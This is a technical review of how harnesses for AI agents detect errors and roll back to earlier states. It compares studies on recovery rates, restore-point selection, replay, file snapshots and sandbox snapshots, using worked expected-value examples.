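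A third study helps separate these explanations because it concerns desktop agents, like those in ReInBench, and still finds little recovery. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six models on long tasks, most of which involve several applications. In each run, they identified the earliest error that the agent had not undone and without which the task could still have succeeded. They then had the same model take over its own run from states between 0 and 25 steps after the error. Without help, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered from 23.7% of these states, while the three models with downloadable weights recovered from less than 5%.

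Much of the difference from the 54.8% in ReInBench comes from which errors were included. Hu and colleagues started from errors that the agent had already failed to recover from once, while ReInBench also includes errors that the agent fixed. Recovery also depends on the kind of error. When the models took over immediately after the error, 33 of their 48 unaided recoveries were from slips such as wrong clicks and typing mistakes, and none were from planning errors. A wrong click is often visible on the next screen, but the screen after a bad plan can look normal.

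Such errors can remain for a long time in the work of coding agents. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop software in successive stages, agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. In 713 of those stages the agents' own final tests passed, but only 24.5% of the 713 also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Knowing where an error is seems to help mainly models that are capable of repairing it, which may explain why the results on hints appear to conflict. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a hint with the error's location raised recovery from 18.0% to 36.8% for the three strongest models, but only from 1.8% to 4.6% for the three weaker ones. The hint also named the application and the type of error, so it contained more information than the location notice in the tool-calling study, but the strength of the model probably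 matters more. Similarly, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 14 of 38 customer-service errors when given the location and 9 without help, while none of the other models corrected any in either case.

### A simple rule for waiting

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected values. The rule below is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Measure every outcome on one scale, such as the chance of completing the task correctly. Suppose the harness can either go back now or wait w steps, at a cost of c per step, and go back then if the agent has not recovered. Let

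- p be the chance that the agent recovers during the wait,
- G be the value of the run after it recovers,
- B be the value of going back after the wait, and
- d be the value that going back loses because of the wait.

Going back now is then worth B + d. Waiting is worth p · G + (1 − p) · B − w · c. Waiting pays if this is more than B + d, which simplifies to

p(G − B) > d + wc.

The left side is the expected benefit of letting the agent recover, and the right side is the loss from the delay. If G is no larger than B, waiting is never worthwhile, because the agent would do at least as well from the restored state.

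In this example, G = 0.8, going back now has a value of 0.6, and each step carries a penalty of c = 0.005. The table shows how high p must be for waiting to be better than going back now.

| Steps waited | Loss from waiting, d | Value of going back later, B | Waiting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

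If the harness can still undo everything after three more steps, d is small and a modest chance of recovery justifies waiting. This is usually the case when an agent has opened the wrong web page. If each step may spread the damage, d is large and waiting is justified only if the agent is more likely than not to recover. In the online shop example, waiting is nearly harmless until the script that backs up the wrong database runs. If the script overwrites the only good backup, and the checkpoint doesn't include that backup, going back becomes worth much less.

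The term d covers only the loss that waiting adds. If an agent has already sent an email that it cannot recall, going back is worth less whether it happens now or later, so the permanent damage is not by itself a reason to hurry. Speed matters when the agent is about to send ten more emails, though the harness can also pause the agent while deciding whether to go back.

### How quickly does waiting become costly?

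Evidence on the size of d is mixed. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of the errors on software functions step by step to see when correction stopped being possible. For nine, it became impossible at the erroneous action itself. For 14, it was still possible at the end of the run, and for seven they could not tell. So in the 23 cases they could settle, correction never became impossible during the later steps. However, these were simple errors in simulated services, and a repair that remains possible may still become harder to find.

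Some agents also add to the damage. In the customer-service runs on fixable errors, gpt-oss-20b failed to correct the error and made another change to the affected phone line or record in 26% of runs, while GPT-6.1-sol never did this. Harness designers should therefore expect a larger d from some models than from others, even for the same error.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents had less time to recover in real command-line runs. The decisive error typically came at step 7, half of the failed runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible signs of trouble appeared around step 16. "Beyond recovery" means that the agent made no successful correction afterwards, so the figure describes what agents managed by forward repair. A harness might still have rescued such a run at step 16 by restoring a checkpoint from step 6. Checkpoints therefore let an agent carry on for longer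 before going back, provided that they cover everything the agent changed.

Delay also makes it harder for the agent to find the cause. The desktop agents that Hu and colleagues tested could see only the 20 most recent screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29.4% of states immediately after the error and 18.2% after 20 steps. After 25 steps, when the screenshot of the error had dropped out of view, none of the six models recovered from any state. Recoveries were already rare at 20 steps, so the drop to zero is based on few cases. The result is still a reason for the harness to keep a full record of the run, even if the agent sees only part of it.

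### Why average recovery rates don't fit the rule

In the rule, p is the chance of recovery during the wait, whereas the recovery rates in ReInBench are the share of errors that agents resolved at any point in the run. Using those rates as p can therefore lead to the wrong decision. The rate for desktop agents, 54.8%, would be above the threshold of 0.16 for harmless delays and below the threshold of 0.63 for damaging ones, but p may be lower than that rate. Web agents resolved 32.8% of their errors, which is well above 0.16, but they resolved only about half of those within three steps. For a three-step wait, p is therefore roughly 0.16, right at the threshold for harmless delays.

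Using averages also ignores differences between errors. Suppose half of an agent's errors are visible slips, with p = 0.9 and d = 0.02, and half are silent errors in stored data, with p = 0.1 and d = 0.3. The averages are p = 0.5 and d = 0.16. With the other numbers as before, a three-step wait is worthwhile if p is above 0.49, so an agent using the averages would always wait. That is clearly wrong for the silent errors, because their p of 0.1 is far below their threshold of 0.63. If the errors that agents rarely notice are also the ones that spread, as in this example, a single policy for all errors does worst on the errors that cause the most damage.

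The values of G and B have to fit the particular error as well. Even when agents in ReInBench resolved every error, they completed only 60.0% of the tasks. Agents can also complete a task without fixing the original error. This happened in 40 of the 84 successful continuations in the simulated personal apps, and the error left in place was sometimes a duplicate payment. If G counts only whether the agent finished, an agent following the rule will carry on too often after errors like that. B depends on the cause of the error, since restoring a state helps little if the agent will make the same choice again.

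Finally, the recovery rates are for confirmed errors, whereas a live harness acts on alarms, some of which are false. When nothing is wrong, the best choice is usually to carry on. This is a reason to wait before going back, at least until a second check has confirmed the error.

### Comparing both choices from the same state

The most direct way to learn when to intervene is to copy a run and continue it with and without the intervention, as in the test of Sentry. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a mild intervention called a refresh, in which the harness fetches the current observation from the environment again. The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in a text simulation. To create errors, the researchers sometimes replaced an observation with one from two actions earlier.

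In 106 tasks with an outdated observation, an immediate refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of seven tasks. When the observation was correct, refreshing turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. A short delay mattered little. Among tasks the agent could normally solve, the effect of an immediate refresh on the success rate was 14.0 percentage points higher after an outdated observation than after a correct one. The difference was the same when the harness waited four actions before refreshing, though the margins of error are wide.

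Xiao and colleagues then trained a rule that predicts the chance of success without a refresh (s₀) and with one (s₁). It triggers a refresh only if an error looks likely, failure looks sufficiently likely, and

(1 − s₀) · s₁ − 2 · s₀ · (1 − s₁) ≥ 0.

The first product is large when the run would probably fail and the refresh would probably save it. The second is large when the refresh would probably ruin a good run, and the factor of 2 makes the rule cautious. Over 300 test runs, the rule raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. A detector that intervened about equally often, but looked only for signs of an error, rescued 6 runs and harmed none. The difference between the two is within the margin of error. The result fits the idea that the harness should estimate the value of both options, but it doesn't show how well a rollback would work, because a refresh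 discards no work.

Rollbacks are especially risky at the start of a run. On question-answering tasks, Vasudev and colleagues found that in nearly all the runs their interventions ruined, the harness had intervened during the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Undoing a single action often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53% success, close to the 54% of their best-tuned detector, but both were below the agent's 57% when left alone. Even with perfect knowledge of which runs would fail, undoing actions would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points to the success rate.

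A harness also can't rely on the agent to choose to go back. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led desktop agents away from a successful course and tested whether they could return to an earlier state through their own mouse and keyboard actions. A return counted as successful only if the screen matched and, to rule out hidden changes, replaying the rest of the original run from that state still produced the right result. Agents that simply carried on seldom restored the earlier state, though they may still have finished the task by another route. The rate of successful returns rose more than tenfold when the researchers gave the job to a dedicated recovery agent, with the target screen and a description of the target state. The agents were largely able to go back, but rarely did so unprompted. Poor attempts to return could also derail a run, so it is only worth telling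 an agent to go back if it can do so accurately.

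## How far back should the agent go?

To roll back, the harness has to choose a restore point. Going one step too far back discards good work, but the agent usually has to repeat only that step. Stopping one step short leaves the cause of the failure in place and can waste the whole next attempt.

### The latest state without the cause

The natural target is the latest restore point from which the cause of failure is gone. Yu and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection, write this rule as

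r* = max { i ∈ [l, u] ∩ Iₜ : Escape(σ(Cᵢ), fₜ) = 1 }.

Here Cᵢ is the checkpoint saved just before action i, and σ(Cᵢ) is a short summary of its state. Iₜ is the set of checkpoints that the harness can restore at step t, [l, u] is the part of the run that probably contains the cause, and fₜ is the diagnosis of the failure. Escape equals 1 if restoring Cᵢ removes the condition that fₜ describes. The maximum picks the latest such checkpoint, which preserves the most work.

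In the online shop example, the configuration file contains the wrong database name at every checkpoint after step 4. Escape is therefore 0 for C₅ to C₉ and 1 for C₄ and earlier, so the agent returns to C₄ and keeps steps 1 to 3. An incomplete diagnosis can make the same rule select the wrong checkpoint. If the diagnosis is only that the backup script, written in step 7, copies the wrong database, the rule selects C₇, where the script does not exist yet but the configuration is still wrong.

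Yu and colleagues have a language model make these judgments in a search that first narrows the range of checkpoints and then picks one. In one run they describe, this went badly. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated house, but early on it picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, so it could not take the cloth. The simulator returns only "Nothing happens" for every impossible action, and the reviewing model wrongly attributed the failure to the sink. The first two rollbacks returned to a state where the agent still held the towel, because the selecting model counted holding it as progress. The fourth rollback returned to the beginning, where the agent's hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again. By then, its notes from earlier attempts wrongly described the cloth as impossible to take.

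A rollback can also succeed despite a wrong diagnosis. In another run, the agent tried to pick up a battery while standing in a different room. The simulator's message implied that the command was badly worded, and the agent repeated that explanation in its notes. The harness then restored a state in which the agent was next to the battery, and the same command worked.

### How far causes lie from symptoms

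The longer an error stays hidden, the further back the agent has to go. In the desktop runs that Hu and colleagues collected, about a fifth of the decisive errors were slips such as wrong clicks. The rest were misreadings of the screen, bad plans and mistakes about when to stop. These stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them became apparent only at the final step.

One of the tasks was to find every recurring charge in a bank account, list the most expensive ones in a memo, and write a joking post about them on a professional network. At step 4 the agent saw a page with seven automatic payments but opened none of them. It left the bank's site at step 14, which the annotators marked as the decisive error. At step 32 it wrote four invented subscriptions into the memo, and at step 64 it published them. The failure became identifiable only then, 50 steps after its cause. Editing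 the post would not correct the memo or supply the missing information about the real charges.

Recovery becomes rarer as the distance grows. Across all six models, agents recovered without help from 7.8% of states immediately after the error, 4.0% of states ten steps later and 2.0% after 20 steps. Some of this decline may come from the selection of errors, because the later states exist only for errors that stayed hidden that long. Distance also matters in terms of how many applications the error has passed through:

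| Applications on the error's path | Recovery without help | Told that an error exists | Told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 3.9% | 8.5% |

When the error had passed through at least two applications, no agent recovered without returning to the application where it began. Without help, agents returned there in 33% of runs and otherwise patched whatever was on the screen. When told where the error began, they returned in 93% of runs, but only about one in ten of those runs ended in recovery. These agents had no saved states to restore, so they had to undo the damage one application at a time. A harness given that location could have restored the state from before the error, though the agent would still have had to make a better choice on the next attempt.

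### Going back a little

Existing systems choose a restore point in several ways. The table shows where some common rules would take the agent in the online shop example, in which a mistake at step 4 makes the tests fail at step 9.

| Rule | Restores the state before | Is the cause gone? |
|---|---|---|
| One step back | Step 9 | No |
| Nearest earlier state with an untried option | Probably step 8 or 9 | No |
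| Earliest error found, at most four steps back | Step 6 | No |
| Start of the failed subtask | Step 4, if the harness treats configuration as a subtask and identifies it as the one that failed | Yes |
| Restart | Step 1 | Yes |

Going back one step is enough if a detector catches each error as soon as it happens. BacktrackAgent, the phone-app agent described earlier, goes back one step and uses a trained judge to check every action. But Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *BEAP-Agent* that desktop agents often recognise an error only several steps after making it, because early actions give little feedback.

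BEAP-Agent follows the rule from depth-first search and returns from a dead end to the nearest earlier state with an untried option. Nobody can list every possible action on a real desktop, so a language model, the Tracker, judges when a path is blocked. A second model tries to return to the earlier state through ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, and the Tracker checks whether it succeeded. If it did, the harness records the failed path, and a third component, the Planner, writes a new plan that avoids it.

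Lu and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The agent completed 28.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks and could easily be due to chance. The agent tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks and reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of its attempts, which took 2.72 steps on average. Removing the Tracker, which also keeps the plan up to date, lowered success more, to 23.6%.

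The nearest untried option may have nothing to do with the cause of the failure. If the mistake was at step 4, an agent following this rule may first try every alternative at steps 9, 8 and 7, all of which will fail. Classical search had the same problem, and in the 1970s Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman proposed dependency-directed backtracking, in which the program records which choices led to a contradiction and returns directly to one of them. Yu and colleagues' rule has the same aim, but a language model has to infer the dependencies.

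### Going back to the earliest error found

GA-Rollback looks for the error itself. In this system, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, a model called the generator acts and another, the assistant, reviews the run after each action. On long tasks the assistant reads from back to front, starting with the latest result. It names the faulty actions and explains what went wrong. If the run has n steps and the earliest faulty action is number t, the rollback covers

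N = n − t + 1

steps. If N is larger than a fixed cap, the harness uses the cap instead. Li and colleagues' reason for the cap is that a very long rollback may lose details. It also limits the loss when the assistant blames a step that is too early, but it guarantees failure when the cause really lies further back.

In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. At action 4 it tries to use the lamp on the clock, but they are on different desks and nothing happens. By action 7 it is only switching the lamp on again. The assistant traces the mistake to action 4 and explains that the agent should carry the clock to the lamp. N is therefore 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and the harness undoes those four actions by resetting the house and repeating actions 1 to 3. It then gives the explanation to the generator, which picks up the clock.

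Two safeguards reduce unnecessary rollbacks. The harness ignores feedback if the assistant's own model assigned its words an average probability below 0.93. In household tasks, the assistant also doesn't intervene until the agent has taken six actions, because exploring a house can look like making mistakes. The harness allows at most six rollbacks per task.

Li and colleagues tested three small models on the Game of 24 (the number puzzle used to test Tree of Thoughts), simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and WebShop. With the strongest of the three, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rates were:

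| Method | Game of 24 | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% |
| ReAct | 7.6% | 89.6% | 26.6% |
| Reflexion, two attempts | 18.8% | 91.8% | 39.6% |
| GA-Rollback | 17.2% | 89.6% | 41.2% |
| GA-Rollback and Reflexion | 23.6% | 92.6% | 45.2% |

The comparison with Reflexion is the most informative about how far back to go, because Reflexion restarts the task with notes from the failed attempt. GA-Rollback did about as well, with an average within two percentage points of Reflexion's for all three models. However, on WebShop it used 34,100 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 7,200 for Reflexion, and took more than three times as long. Having a model review the run after every action added much more computation than repeating fewer steps saved. For this model, combining the two methods worked better than either alone on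 all three benchmarks, but it also gave the agent more chances.

The quality of the diagnosis mattered. With the generator unchanged, replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant with a 72-billion-parameter one raised success from 6.8% to 19.4% on the Game of 24 and from 82.8% to 90.3% on ALFWorld. GA-Rollback also beat a breadth-first Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, by 18.4% to 6.4% with Qwen2.5-14B, but used twice as many tokens. Li and colleagues report that long household tasks remained difficult, particularly choosing which step to return to.

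When Yu and colleagues reran GA-Rollback on newer models with a cap of four steps, its advantage over ReAct mostly disappeared. Averaged over three benchmarks, its success rate was higher than ReAct's with Qwen3-14B (41.0% against 39.2%) but lower with DeepSeek-V3 (47.7% against 62.9%) and Qwen3.8-27B (70.0% against 71.9%). Yu and colleagues were comparing GA-Rollback with their own method and may have tuned GA-Rollback less carefully. Still, the pattern fits the earlier point about false alarms, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes has more good work to lose from each unnecessary rollback.

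### Going back to the start of a subtask

A harness for a structured workflow can use restore points that developers chose in advance. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) divides such a workflow into subtasks. For each one, the developers specify where it begins, when its result counts as settled, what later subtasks use from it, and which of its effects the harness must not roll back. The harness saves a checkpoint when a subtask begins and another when its result is settled. After a failure, the harness identifies the subtask that failed and restores its latest suitable checkpoint. If there is none, the harness reruns the whole task.

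DART can also redo one subtask while keeping finished work from others, whereas the other methods discard everything after the restore point. The kept work can then conflict with the redone subtask's new output. Suppose one subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and a later one picks a time and sends the invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be out of date, the harness could restore and repeat only the calendar subtask, but the invitations would still name a time that the corrected list may not contain. DART therefore blocks a local rollback if finished work depends on the output that the rollback would discard.

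Yang and colleagues injected failures into workflows for navigation, scheduling and diagnosis. When the agent had to preserve work that was already settled, DART recovered in every case by repeating a median of one or two steps. Rerunning the whole task also worked, but took a median of 16.5 to 29 steps. Returning to the start of the failed subtask never succeeded in these cases, so rolling back too far made the task fail rather than just adding steps. In ordinary cases, with no settled work to preserve, returning to the start of the subtask worked as well as DART.

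The researchers also examined 47 recovery decisions. DART had allowed 35 local rollbacks, none of them unsafe, and had correctly blocked the other 12. These results apply only to explicit failures, such as timeouts and missing inputs, in workflows whose dependencies people have already described. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this limits the method's use for open-ended agents. For example, an agent that invents its own plan for repairing a program has no list of reviewed subtasks to return to.

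### Can a model name the decisive step?

Outside such workflows, a model usually has to work out where the run went wrong. WebRollback, for instance, lets the model name the step to return to. A 2025 benchmark, Who&When, tests whether a model can identify the agent responsible and the decisive step from the record of a failed run by several cooperating agents. The best results were about 54% for the agent and only about 14% for the step. The models tested are now well out of date, so these figures don't show how accurate current ones are. Two 2026 benchmarks, Who&When Pro and LongRCA Bench, test the same ability, the latter on long runs.

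Naming the exact step is also a stricter test than a rollback requires. If the model names a step shortly before the true cause, the rollback still removes the error and loses only a little extra work, but if it names a later step, the error remains. Measuring how often the model names the true step or one slightly before it would therefore be more useful than measuring only exact matches.

Hu and colleagues offer more recent but indirect evidence. For the three strongest models, a hint giving the error's location raised recovery by 18.8 percentage points, while a notice telling them to find an earlier error themselves raised it by only 6.3. Immediately after an error, the notice mostly helped with misread details, which agents caught when they looked again, while the location mostly helped with bad plans.

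Hu and colleagues needed many failures with known causes to train a model to look further back. Their method, ReRail, links short desktop tasks into longer ones, so that a value originally given in the instructions has to come from an earlier application. A program carries out each combined task correctly and records the right value at every step. When an agent later fails the task, the harness can find the decisive error automatically by comparing the agent's run with this record. It then lets a model continue from up to 25 steps after the error, giving increasingly detailed hints until the model recovers. The training data include the recovery but not the hints, so the trained model has to learn to find the error unaided.

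After training on 8,577 such recoveries, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered from 10.3% of its own failed states, compared with 0.35% before. It recovered from 14.3% of states five steps after the error and 5.0% after 15, but from none after 20 or 25. Training on a similar amount of error-free work left recovery at 0.35%.

A model that learns to go back too readily can do worse overall. In one variation of the experiment, the researchers trained the model on combined tasks without the verified record. It recovered more often, from 13.0% of failed states, but its success rate on tasks from the beginning was 17.2%, compared with 24.5% for the model trained with the record. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher recovery rate to indiscriminate resets of earlier work. Such resets help in a test where every run contains an error, but they do harm in ordinary use because many runs contain no error.

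### Choosing a depth when the diagnosis is uncertain

When several steps could have caused a failure, the latest plausible restore point is not always the best one to try first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure appears at step 15, and that the probability of being the cause is 15% for step 12, 70% for step 7 and 15% for step 4. If the harness restores a state that is too late, it can detect this only when the agent reaches step 15 and fails again. Assume also that the agent makes the right choice once it restarts from a state before the true cause, and that restoring a state takes no time or compute.

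Returning to before step 12 means redoing 4 steps, returning to before step 7 means redoing 9, and returning to before step 4 means redoing 12. The expected numbers of redone steps are:

| Restore points, in order | Calculation | Expected redone steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12, then 7, then 4 | 4 + 0.85 × 9 + 0.15 × 12 | 13.45 |
| Before 7, then 4 | 9 + 0.15 × 12 | 10.8 |
| Before 4 | 12 | 12 |

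Going back to before step 7 is best because it removes the cause of the failure in 85% of cases, including those in which the cause is step 12. Moving back gradually takes the most work because the agent nearly always redoes the last four steps without fixing the problem and then has to redo them again.

The ranking depends on the probabilities. Trying the state before step 12 first takes 4 steps and saves 9 if step 12 is the cause, so it is better than starting before step 7 only if the probability that step 12 is the cause is above 4/9, or about 44%. Going straight to the state before step 4 is better than starting before step 7 if the probability that step 4 is the cause is above 25%. A perfect diagnosis would reduce the expected number of steps to 0.15 × 4 + 0.70 × 9 + 0.15 × 12 = 8.7. Further investigation can therefore save at most 2.1 steps on average in this example, which limits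 how many model calls it is worth using.

Earlier feedback makes it more worthwhile to try a shallow rollback first. If a test could show after one redone step that the cause was still present, moving back gradually would take 9.7 steps on average and starting before step 7 would take 9.6, so the order would hardly matter. This is a reason to add a test soon after a likely cause, even if the test doesn't prevent the error.

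Restoration that takes a lot of work has the opposite effect. Moving back gradually takes two rollbacks on average, starting before step 7 takes 1.15, and going straight to before step 4 takes one. If each rollback takes more work than eight ordinary steps, the single deep rollback takes the least work overall. The same is true if the harness has to replay the earlier actions and each takes as much work as a new one. Every attempt then takes 15 steps, including replayed ones, wherever the agent resumes, so the expected totals for the three strategies are 30, 17.25 and 15 steps, respectively.

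The assumption that the agent chooses correctly the second time matters too. If it may repeat its mistake, the harness can't tell from another failure at step 15 whether the restore point was too late or the agent went wrong again from a good one. Both happened in the run with the hand towel. So before rolling back further, the harness should check whether the agent did anything differently after the last rollback.

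## How is an earlier state actually brought back?

Once the harness has chosen a restore point, it can return there by methods ranging from pressing a browser's back button to copying the memory of every running program. These methods differ mainly in how much of the environment they restore. A method that restores too little leaves the agent in a mixture of old and new state that never occurred in the original run.

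| Method | What it restores | What it takes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back button or saved web address | The page | One page load | Typed text and unsaved settings disappear |
| Replay | Everything the repeated actions produce | A reset, then time for every action | The environment behaves differently the second time |
| File or version-control snapshot | Files in one folder | About 0.1 to 10 seconds | Running programs and databases keep their later state |
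| Container or process snapshot | Files and running programs in a sandbox | Milliseconds to several seconds | Services outside the sandbox keep their later state |
| Undoing through ordinary actions | Whatever the agent manages to reverse | Several model calls | The agent stops in a state that only looks right |

### Going back to a web page

A web agent can return to an earlier page by pressing the back button or opening a URL that the harness saved. This works well when the URL determines what the page shows, as it often does for search results. But typing a delivery address into a form usually doesn't change the URL, so opening it again gives an empty form. Ticked boxes and open menus can disappear in the same way.

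*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary state, such as scroll positions and open tabs, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the website's server. Opening an address resets the page's temporary state but not its persistent state. If the agent has put a product in the shopping basket, the product will still be there after the agent goes back to the product page.

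Most desktop programs have no equivalent of a saved web address. Bang and colleagues classify only about 13% of the tasks in the desktop benchmark OSWorld as web tasks.

### Replaying the recorded actions

Replay can also restore typed text, because the harness resets the environment and types the text again. GA-Rollback returns to earlier states this way. The harness doesn't have to save a snapshot at every step, but it needs an environment it can reset, which rules out most live websites and a user's own computer.

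Replay takes longer the further into the run the restore point lies. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that each return took 14.2 seconds on average for a coding agent that used tree search to repair programs. About half of that time was spent repeating actions, and most of the rest was spent restarting the agent's working process and reloading its data. One search made about 28 returns, so replay would add more than six minutes to it.

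Replay also fails if the environment has changed. If a shop has added a product since the first visit, a recorded click on the third search result opens the wrong page. Even in simulated desktops, small differences in timing can disrupt a replay. Bang and colleagues waited ten seconds after every action and, in one experiment, tried each replay up to three times. They still had to exclude some tasks because the replay failed.

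### WebOperator: a short replay with a trial run

WebOperator combines saved addresses with replay. Suppose an agent on a railway website has opened a booking form, typed a passenger's name and ticked a box for a discount card. It then follows a link to another page, and the harness decides to return to the half-filled form. It does so in four steps:

1. The harness finds the nearest page that it can reopen directly. During the run, it marks a page as suitable if refreshing leaves the page unchanged and its address differs from the previous page's. The empty booking form passes this test, but the half-filled one does not.
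2. It opens that page in a new browser tab and leaves the current tab alone.
3. It repeats the remaining actions, typing the name and ticking the box. Before each action, it checks that the page element it needs is still there, has the same properties and has similar surroundings. It doesn't require an identical page, since unrelated parts may have changed.
4. If every check succeeds, the harness continues in the new tab and closes the old one. If any check fails, it closes the new tab and chooses another action to try.

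The trial run protects only the original tab. A form submitted in the new tab would still reach the website's server, so the harness also has to identify actions that may change stored data. Before acting, it treats clicking a button or pressing Enter as potentially destructive unless the button's label, such as "search" or "back", suggests otherwise. It generally postpones potentially destructive actions in favour of safer ones.

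After the action, the harness checks the requests the browser sent. By convention, a GET request only reads data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. If the action changed something, the harness discards all earlier restore points and continues the search from the current page, so WebOperator never backtracks past such a change. The first rule is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged turned out to change data. The second rule depends on websites following the convention, so it would miss changes made through a GET request.

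Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator with GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. It completed 54.6% of the tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 42.7% with a limit of 10. Earlier tree-search agents using the same model completed between 19.2% and 37.2%, although those figures come from their own papers and the step limits differed. About 40% of WebOperator's successful runs included at least one backtrack. On 129 tasks on real websites, it completed 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for an earlier agent, AgentOccam.

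A separate test on 155 WebArena tasks shows where the improvement came from. Each row adds a feature to the version above it.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action per step | 47.7% | 74 |
| Rejects invalid actions and offers only those possible on the page | 53.5% | 83 |
| Proposes several varied actions | 54.8% | 85 |
| Simple tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
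| Screening for destructive actions, and direct jumps to saved pages | 51.6% | 80 |
| New rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% | 91 |
| Trial run in a new tab | 60.0% | 93 |

With simple backtracking added, the agent solved five fewer tasks. The largest gain came from the rule for choosing the next action. That rule uses the screening to postpone risky steps, so the screening may matter more than its own row indicates. The trial run added only two solved tasks, which could be chance. With all the search features, the agent solved eight more tasks than the best version without search.

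The trial run is more useful as a safeguard than as a way of reaching more states. On a website that changes constantly, it may fail every time. The agent can then only move forward, as in greedy execution.

### Snapshots of files

A coding agent's harness can save the working folder by copying it or by recording its contents with Git, the standard version-control program. Dong and colleagues put the time to save or restore at 0.1 to 1 second with Git and 0.1 to 10 seconds with a folder copy.

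Restoring a file snapshot would only partly undo the agent's changes to the online shop in the earlier example. Returning the folder to its state before step 4 removes the wrong database name and the backup script, but the tables in "shop_old" remain if the database keeps its data outside the folder. The shop that the agent started in step 8 also keeps running with the wrong name in memory. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) lists other state that files may not capture, including background jobs and the settings of an open command-line session.

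Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much this missing state matters. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved, caused one failure at a random point in each run, and then restored the run with different amounts of saved state. The remaining actions came from the recording of the original run in one version of the test and from a live model in the other.

| Recovery | Solved with recorded actions | Solved with a live model |
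|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

With the recorded actions, restoring the files but not the running programs was not enough in about half of the tasks. A live model could sometimes rebuild what was missing, which helped when it had only the conversation, but when it also had the files, it did worse than the recorded actions. Wu and colleagues explain that a model may notice something missing and disturb the run further by trying to fix it. Restarting always worked here, but the median task took 1.55 times as long with the live model. The agent had also already solved these tasks, so restarting would work less well after a genuine mistake.

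### What rewind restores in coding products

Several coding products let users return to an earlier point. The entries below for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, follow GitHub's documentation. Those for Replit, an online development service, follow Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the description by Wu and colleagues.

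| Product | What rewind restores | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Conversation and files | Misses files changed by shell commands, installed packages and running programs |
| Copilot CLI | Conversation and the whole workspace, including changes made by shell commands | Also reverts the user's own edits and deletes files created since the snapshot |
| Replit | Conversation, files, packages and settings | Restores the development database only if the user selects it, and never the production database |

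Copilot CLI's wider coverage means that a user who has been editing alongside the agent loses those edits too when rewinding. The rewind is permanent and deletes all later snapshots and the session history after the chosen point. It works only in a Git repository with at least one commit.

Replit lets users move forward again after a rollback if they have made no new changes. In the online shop example, its default setting would return the files to an earlier version but leave the tables in the wrong database.

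The timing of snapshots limits the choice of restore point. Copilot CLI takes one each time the user enters a prompt. If a single prompt asked for the whole online shop, the only restore point would be the one before step 1, so going back would mean starting over. Replit's agent saves checkpoints at milestones, such as a finished feature.

### Snapshots of running programs

To restore running programs as well as files, the harness has to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. It can then save the whole virtual machine, or use a program such as CRIU to save the memory and open files of individual processes.

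Dong and colleagues compared these methods in tree searches on software-repair tasks:

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CRIU and file snapshots | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

An agent that rolls back only occasionally spends far more time saving states than restoring them. With E2B, saving after each of 50 steps would take about 54 seconds in total, while one rollback would take less than half a second.

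DeltaBox, built by Dong and colleagues, is faster because it saves only what has changed. About 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data changed between consecutive steps. At each checkpoint, the system makes the current layer of file changes read-only and puts a new layer on top. It also creates a frozen copy of the agent's working process, which shares unchanged memory with the original. To go back, the system switches to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. Files and memory match because DeltaBox saves both in the same pause between actions.

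DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the language model, so saving causes no delay. Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of total running time, compared with 42% for E2B and 46% for CubeSandbox. However, DeltaBox's frozen copies fill up memory if the harness never deletes any, and processes with several active threads need a slower method. It also does not save files outside the folder it manages.

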